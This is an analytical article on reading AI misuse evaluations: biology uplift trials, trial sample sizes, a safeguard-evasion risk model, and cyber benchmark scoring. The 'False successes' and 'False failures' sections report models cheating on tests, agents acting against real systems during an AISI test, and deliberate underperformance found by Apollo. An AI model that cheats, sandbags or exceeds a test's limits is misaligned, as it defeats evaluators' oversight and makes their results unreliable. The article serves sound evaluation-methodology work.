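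After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1, even though the AI group did slightly worse on the core sequence, because it also draws on the other tasks, and the AI group did better on most of those. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all the tasks, but the wrong sequences suggest that it doesn't.

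Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which is fair for one person, but the range of possible effects widens when several people try. If the internet group's true success rate is exactly 6.6%, there is a 49% chance that at least one of ten independent novices completes the core sequence. Across the interval for the core sequence, the corresponding chance with AI ranges from 37% to 81%. These figures apply to a simplified exercise, in which the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants never had to join the tasks into one project.

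The trial may have understated what AI can do. Participants had to learn to use the models well, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models are also more than a year old now. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. But this is a developer's judgement about skilled groups, and it doesn't show what a novice would achieve in a laboratory.

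Trials that use written problems show much larger effects than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of written problems (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Laboratory attempts are scarcer and harder to check than written answers, so an evaluator shouldn't use the ratio from one kind of trial to predict the ratio in the other.

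### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but the actual rates were much lower. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

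n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

p₀ and p₁ are the shares of people in the two groups who succeed. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level.

| Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 66 |
| 12% | 27% | 106 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
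| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |

Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% takes about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. That rise would worry a misuse evaluator, because the chance that at least one of ten actors succeeds goes up by 25 percentage points. A trial of ordinary size can easily miss a rise this size, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety.

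Many trials are far smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein fragment. Hong and colleagues count it among earlier hands-on studies with ten participants or fewer. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. If 5% of people could succeed unaided, a control group of ten would have a 60% chance of containing no successes. Trials this small can compare average scores, but they can hardly measure a low success rate.

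Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to METR (2026), a research organisation where one of the trial's authors works. Most of the costs were fixed, so a trial five times as large would cost much less than five times as much. But a team of four spent more than a year on the project, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper automated tests still predict what people can do.

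The trial has made the next one easier to plan. Experts used to disagree about how often novices would succeed unaided, but METR points out that there is now a measured rate. With the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, detecting a rise of 15 percentage points would take only about 80 people per group.

Researchers can also get more information from the same participants by measuring progress instead of final success, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 steps. Only nine people succeeded in the main comparison, whereas nearly everyone contributes information about progress. But faster progress through the early steps won't help an actor who is bound to fail at the last step, so the evaluator has to show that AI helps with the steps where people usually fail.

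### Average scores and the best participants

For many kinds of misuse, the concern is the one person in a thousand who succeeds, and we may learn little about that person from the average participant. A public dispute over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) involved both average scores and high scores.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts were given a research version that did not refuse, while the students were given the ordinary version. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students.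 The ordinary version's refusals may explain part of this difference.

Neither increase was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when researchers run many tests. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only difference tested.

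Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the study was much more worrying than OpenAI suggested. In his view, the obvious question was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single question needs no correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task and found no statistically significant differences. Marcus was not reassured, because the threshold was arbitrary and a single malicious expert who gets "over the hump" could be enough. On the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it.

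He was right about the average. Correcting for multiple tests protects against false alarms, but OpenAI acknowledged that in this kind of study a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. An evaluator can avoid the need for a correction by naming one main comparison before the study, as Hong and colleagues did.

His evidence about the best experts is weaker. With 25 people per group, 4 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 36%, and 1 success with anything from 0.1% to 20%. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the fifty experts would have reached the threshold anyway, at least four would have been in the GPT-4 group 17% of the time. There were also five tasks to choose from, and if they were independent and had similar numbers, at least one would show a split this uneven 62% of the time. Detecting a real rise from 4% to 16% would take about 94 experts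 per group.

Marcus also notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only once in 32 times if each task were an independent coin toss. But the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group included a few unusually able experts, they would have raised its scores on every task, so the agreement between tasks is much less surprising than it would be if the tasks were independent.

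One expert could still be enough, which is a reason to look beyond the average score, because the share of people with high scores can change very differently from the average. Suppose unaided scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. About 6.7% of people then score at least 8. If an AI system raises everyone's score by 0.88 points, that share becomes 14.5%, and the chance that at least one of ten people reaches 8 rises from 50% to 79%. If the system helps only the weakest participants, the average could rise by the same amount while the share scoring at least 8 stayed at 6.7%. If it increases the standard deviation to 2.5 without changing the average, the share rises to 11.5%, but a comparison of averages would miss the increase.

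Counting high scores has the drawback of requiring a larger sample. In the example where everyone gains 0.88 points, detecting the change in the average takes about 80 people per group, while detecting the change in the share above 8 takes about 240. A test of the average is therefore more sensitive when AI helps everyone equally, but it is nearly useless when AI helps only the people near the top. Since nobody knows in advance which will happen, a trial should report both measures.

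A threshold is also useful only to the extent that it reflects real success. OpenAI chose a score of 8 as a level of concern, though it says that in principle only a 10 means that someone has successfully planned the step. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that even "mild uplift" may overstate the result, because the study tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything.

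Anthropic used a different rule for each of its two Mythos Preview trials. In the virus protocol trial, it would have considered the result notable if participants averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of a possible 18. In the second trial, ten biologists tried to plan a catastrophic attack. A single plan that graders found both credible and substantially improved by the model would have been enough, but none met that standard.

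The rule based on an average could miss the result that matters. If three of twelve participants wrote protocols with no critical failures and the other nine had six each, the average would be 4.5. That is far from the limit of 1.8 and slightly worse than the actual 4.3, although three people would have avoided every known critical failure. Anthropic's published details show that this didn't happen, since no participant produced a complete protocol and all but two had at least four critical failures. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. This small trial therefore found that the newer model improved the average, but it found no improvement in the best protocol.

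The best score in a group is a poor measure of uplift because it depends on the group's size. The Mythos Preview group had twelve people and the internet-only group had six. If scores follow a bell curve and the AI system has no effect, the best of twelve people will still beat the best of six by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The best score also comes from one person, who may simply be exceptional.

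The share of participants who reach a threshold is easier to compare between groups of different sizes, if it is reported with an interval. If none of twelve participants succeed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%. At that rate, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of ten similar people succeeds.

### From time invested to yearly risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an uplift model that starts from how long an actor would keep going, which neither a number of attempts nor a share of participants measures. The model is for developers who want to show that safeguards keep the risk from novices low. The paper defines an attempt as a whole campaign in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so one attempt may contain many of the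 tries that pass@k counts.

The model needs four inputs for a world without the AI system, and experts have to estimate all of them:

- the number of attempts per year, a
- the expected damage per success, D
- the time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the actor invests time t
- the distribution of willingness to spend time, f(t), which gives the share of actors who invest each amount of time

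The expected damage per year is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over all actors, from those who give up quickly to those who continue for years. The developer calculates this once with the curve for no AI system and once with the curve for the system as released. The difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the risk without AI contains the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

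The developer finds the curve for the released system by starting with the curve for a version without safeguards. Specialists then try to get harmful requests past the safeguards and record how long this takes. If an actor would need three months to reach a certain chance of success without safeguards, and evading them to get the necessary answers adds two months, the curve for the released system reaches that chance at five months. This method assumes that safeguards reduce risk only by delaying actors, many of whom will give up before the fifth month.

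As a hypothetical example, suppose an actor can make one attempt a month, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success without AI and a 2% chance with an unprotected model, and safeguards double the time each attempt takes.

| Time invested | Share of actors | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 80% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 months | 15% | 3.0% | 11.4% | 5.9% |
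| 12 months | 5% | 5.8% | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| Average chance of success | | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.1% |

With ten attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $1.5 million without AI, $6.0 million with the unprotected model and $3.1 million with safeguards. The uplift is therefore about $4.4 million a year without safeguards and $1.5 million with them. Without AI, the 5% of actors who continue for a year cause 19% of the expected damage, so errors about this small group have a disproportionate effect on the estimate.

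Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values to compensate. The most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same when people have AI. If twenty people a year tried instead of ten because of a capable assistant, the uplift with safeguards would be $4.6 million, more than the model without safeguards adds with ten. The expected-harm formula of Anterola and colleagues allows a different number of attempts with AI, but somebody still has to estimate that number, and they can't do so from a trial with recruited volunteers.

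Another assumption is that actors keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. If safeguards made each try take six times as long, an actor who invested a year would have a 4.0% chance of success with the system, compared with 5.8% without it. The formula would then give a negative uplift, wrongly implying that releasing the model reduced the risk. A sensible actor would stop using the system, so at each time an evaluator should use the higher of the two curves, with the system or without it.

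Because attempts take time, a sudden failure of the safeguards doesn't raise the risk all at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a method of evading every safeguard became public. With their example values, the risk took about three months to cross the developer's limit, which was enough time for a developer that could respond within one month. The developer would not have that much time if an actor could carry out the harm in a few days.

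Human trials can replace some of the guesswork about how the chance of success rises with time spent. Hong and colleagues recorded when each participant completed each task, so their data show the share who had finished by a given day of their exercise, with and without AI. The data end after eight weeks, or at most 156 hours of work, while the actors who account for much of the risk in this model may continue for many months.

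## Checking a published result

Two models that are about equally capable can have very different published scores on the same benchmark if the scores are calculated differently. CyScenarioBench is a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios, or 64%, counting a scenario as solved if any attempt succeeded. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report a developer publishes with a new model) gives a score of 33.7%, which is the average success rate over all attempts on only nine scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol's average over all attempts was 28%, so Opus 5 may even be the better of the two.

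### The scoring rules that developers use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains three cyber tests, each with its own rule.

| Test | Runs per task | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 16 | Pass@12 | None |
| CVE-Bench (real flaws in web applications) | 3 | Pass@1 | Consistency lowers an attacker's costs and helps them avoid detection |
| Simulated networks | 16 | Pass if any run succeeds | None |

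The CVE-Bench rule is based on a threat model in which defenders can look for large numbers of attempts, so an attacker who needs only a few is more dangerous. OpenAI doesn't explain why an attacker would get 12 attempts at a capture-the-flag challenge. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the same rule, also without explanation.

OpenAI calculates pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (runs), which could mean two things. If it picks the best 12 of the 16 runs, a single success gives a score of 100%, so the score measures whether there was at least one success in 16. In that case, the unbiased estimate of pass@12 would be 75%. If OpenAI instead means the best of several set-ups, picking the luckiest one also raises the score.

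The pass-or-fail rule for networks hides even more. GPT-5.5 Instant passed 10 of 13 scenarios, so between 10 (5%) and 160 (77%) of its 208 runs succeeded. It failed one basic scenario but passed an expanded version of it. The failure may have been bad luck, because if its success rate per attempt, p, was 10% on the basic scenario, all 16 runs would fail 19% of the time.

In the 2025 card, OpenAI calculates intervals for pass@1 by resampling the runs of each task, and warns that they can be too narrow. If all 16 runs of a task fail, every resample contains only failures and the interval shrinks to zero, even though a success rate p of up to 17% would still be plausible.

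In Anthropic's Cybench evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten trials of each of the 35 challenges tested. (Cybench has 40 challenges, but Anthropic couldn't run five of them on its infrastructure, and it gave the comparison models 30 trials each.) Ten successes in ten trials still leave a per-attempt success probability, p, as low as 69% plausible for any one challenge. That uncertainty matters little if an attacker can retry, since two attempts at 69% give a 90% chance of at least one success. The bigger problem is that a perfect score can't distinguish Mythos Preview from a better model. Anthropic considers the benchmark too easy to be informative, and the Opus 5 card omits it.

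A total count of successes can mislead if it doesn't show how they are spread over tasks. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known browser flaws, Anthropic reports 99 complete exploits for Opus 5 and 132 for Mythos 5. Each model had ten trials per flaw, five of them with prompts to keep trying. If each trial yields at most one complete exploit, the 99 exploits could cover as few as 10 flaws or as many as 41, and the 132 could cover as few as 14. The totals don't show which model exploited more flaws.

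A test that used 50 groups of Firefox crashes has a similar problem. Each group got five trials, 250 in total, and the model could pick any of the crashes to develop into an exploit. Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. The trials were therefore closer to 250 runs of one task than to five runs of 50 tasks, and they gave little evidence of how the model would do on other flaws. Anthropic noticed this and ran a second version without the two flaws.

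Published cost figures can leave out money spent on failures. The 2025 OpenAI card gives Irregular's average costs per success as $3.70 to $12.90, depending on the type of challenge, but only for challenges that the model solved. An attacker doesn't know in advance which targets are beyond the model, and will spend money on those too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs cost much less than with GPT-5.6 Sol at the same token price. But failed runs can account for nearly all of the spending, so this alone doesn't show that the total cost per success fell.

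### Auditing one result

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each.

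A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI then tested an early version of Opus 5, again with 100 million tokens per attempt, and it succeeded in 8 of 10, as Anthropic's system card confirms. The exact confidence intervals are wide in every case.

| Model | Successes | 95% interval for p | Estimated pass@5 | Pass@5 across the interval |
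|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 92% | 29% to 99.5% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 100% | 78% to practically 100% |
| Opus 5, early version | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% | 100% | 95% to practically 100% |

The April result could come from a model that fails nine times in ten or from one that succeeds more than half the time. An actor with five attempts has an estimated 92% chance of at least one success, but that chance could be as low as 29%. The formula gives 100% whenever four or fewer of the ten runs fail, because any five runs must then include a success, so the estimates of 100% don't mean that success is certain.

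Ten runs are also too few for most comparisons. If Opus 5 and the April version of Mythos Preview were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 successes to 3 in ten runs each would happen about 7% of the time. The data fit AISI's judgement that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, but they also fit a moderate difference.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16. Three of Mythos Preview's runs completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. An intruder who kept that progress after a failed run would do better than the pass@5 figures suggest.

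Models can also rank differently by best run than by average. On Doing Life, a similar AISI network with some basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in its best run, one step further than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. But it completed fewer steps on average than either, so the comparison again depends on how many attempts the actor has.

None of these results measures uplift directly, because AISI didn't test what an attacker could do with the same time and money but no AI system. The estimate of 20 hours for an expert suggests that a novice would have little chance alone, but nobody tested that either. The closest thing to a baseline is the previous model, Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its runs. If the two models were equally good, all three successes in the twenty runs would come from the same model 21% of the time. The extra six steps are better evidence of improvement than the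 three full successes.

### What a live defender would change

AISI's networks record detections, but nobody acts on them, and the model loses nothing by setting off alerts. To see how much this could matter, suppose that defenders have the same chance, d, of noticing and stopping the attack at each step. An attack that would otherwise succeed 30% of the time then succeeds with probability

0.3 × (1 − d)^32

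Suppose also that a detection ends the campaign, and that a failed run gets through 18 steps before it stalls.

| Chance of detection per step (d) | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 83% |
| 1% | 22% | 49% |
| 2% | 16% | 30% |
| 5% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 1% | 1% |

(The top right figure is 83% instead of 92% because this calculation takes p as exactly 30%.)

With a 5% chance of detection per step, retries add almost nothing, because most failed attempts end the campaign. These values are invented and could be wrong in either direction. A stalled run will keep trying things until it runs out of tokens, which gives defenders more to notice than 18 steps would, but a model with a reason to avoid detection might set off far fewer alerts. The networks already record detections, so AISI could begin to answer this question by publishing how many successful runs would have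 finished before the first alert, or within an hour of it.

One of OpenAI's simulated networks temporarily locks out an agent that sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed this scenario and GPT-5.5 Instant failed it. But a pass requires only one success in 16 runs, and a temporary lockout is much milder than losing access permanently.

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded "in every completed run", while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and on why any were left incomplete. A success rate p as low as 29% would still be plausible after three successes in three runs, and one as low as 69% after ten in ten.

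Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at median costs of $168 and $429. The network had automated protection on its computers but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. A security team working round the clock would have had most of a day to react even to the faster model.

### False successes

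Some runs pass the check without showing the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation records for such runs and had people confirm what it found. On Cybench, GPT-5 had found the answer to a challenge online three times, and o3 had done so once. CAISI also discovered that it had left one Cybench answer in a configuration file, where agents found it. In another test, agents had to disable a server by using a particular flaw, but GPT-4o flooded the server with data instead.

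Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's tests, but attempts to cheat were much more common. For example, all the models CAISI checked tried to guess Cybench answers, and none guessed right.

Repeated runs can turn a small cheating rate into a large error. Suppose a model can't do any of 40 tasks, but passes 1% of its runs on each task by using a shortcut. Its pass@1 is 1%, which is a small error. If a task counts as solved when any of 16 runs passes, each task has a 15% chance of a false pass, and the model will appear to solve about six of the 40. The error is smaller if the cheating is concentrated in a few tasks. If the model cheats on 40% of its runs on one task and never on the others, pass@1 is still 1%, but only that task gets a false pass. CAISI's records look more like this second case, because several models used the same loopholes in the same tasks.

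Removing internet access prevents agents from looking up answers, but a real attacker has the internet. AISI gave its agents access for this reason, until some of them used it to act against real systems during a test. By October 2026, AISI had tightened the controls and begun monitoring runs as they happened, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A reader comparing results from before and after such a change should check which tools the agents had. New tasks with no published solutions protect better against lookups, because agents can still search for general information as an attacker would.

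Runs in which the model cheated are also hard to score. METR measures the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Its June 2026 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a cheating run as a success assumes that the model could have done the task without cheating, and counting it as a failure assumes that it couldn't. To find out, the evaluator has to close the loophole and run the task again.

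A success that relies on an unplanned shortcut can still count. On Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers. Real networks have mistakes like this too, and an attacker would use them. But a success that depends on one is weaker evidence that the models can get through a network whose defences all work as designed.

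AI judges can also count failed attempts as successes. In Anthropic's ExploitGym results, each model judges whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. Part of any gap between two models' scores could therefore come from differences in how they judge.

### False failures

Refusal is the most visible reason a model can score below its ability. On one of OpenAI's multiple-choice biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier models because it refused more questions, and it fell short of the expert benchmark of 80%. OpenAI rightly also published the score with every refusal counted as correct, which was 83.3%. The model's score without refusals would lie somewhere between the two, so this test can't show whether it has passed the expert level.

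Short budgets are harder to spot, because a run that stops too early looks like any other failure. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects more tokens would have helped. Newer models may also need more time for the same number of steps. Anthropic raised the time limit on ExploitBench from 5 to 12 hours so that models that think longer wouldn't run out of time before using their 300 turns.

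For its hardest tests, Irregular reports the success rate with whichever agent program worked best. This is sensible because an attacker would also look for a good program, but the highest of several measured rates tends to overstate that program's true rate. If five programs each have 20 runs and a true success rate of 10%, the highest measured rate will average about 18%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the program on one set of runs and reporting its success rate on a fresh set.

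A test's design can lead a model to spend its effort on an approach that fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the Firefox test after Anthropic removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. From reading a few of the runs, Anthropic suspects that the model recognised those flaws as promising and spent its effort on them but couldn't complete the task, and that it explored further once they were removed.

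Sometimes a published score is wrong because the grader made errors. Anthropic found that its Cybench grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, so its newer scores for older models may differ from the ones it first published. The tested version of a model may also differ from the one people can use. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5, and its two results for Mythos Preview came from different versions.

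A model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.2 Thinking for OpenAI, found that the model occasionally underperformed deliberately when its instructions gave it a reason to. It also said the model may be more aware of being tested than some of its predecessors. These findings don't show that the model held back in its cyber or biology tests. If a model did hold back in such tests, extra runs wouldn't reveal it, because every failure would have the same cause.

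### What a reporting standard can fix

Developers following STREAM (ChemBio), the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, should publish summary statistics with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs used to calculate them. Some institutes already report some of this information for cyber tests. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows 95% intervals on its ExploitBench chart.

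Readers can't work out pass@k from the average success rate and the number of runs alone, because pass@k also depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. Developers should therefore also publish the number of successes on each task, which is only ten numbers for a test of ten tasks.

### A checklist for readers

| Look for | What to ask | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| k | How many attempts does the score allow, and why that many? | Don't compare the score with any other |
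| n | How many runs did each task get, and did any not count? | Treat 0% and 100% as weak evidence |
| Successes per task | Do a few tasks account for most of the successes? | Don't convert the average into pass@k |
| Budget | What were the limits on tokens, time and turns, and did failed runs hit them? | Treat the score as a lower bound |
| Check | Who or what decided that a run succeeded, and did anyone read the successful runs? | Be wary of tasks with only one success |
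| Baseline | What could the same actor do without this system? | Read the result as capability, not uplift |
| Interval | Does it cover chance in the runs, the choice of tasks, or both? | Calculate one from n and the successes |
| Threat model | Who is the attacker, can they recognise a success, and what does a failure cost them? | Work out the result for one attempt as well as for many |
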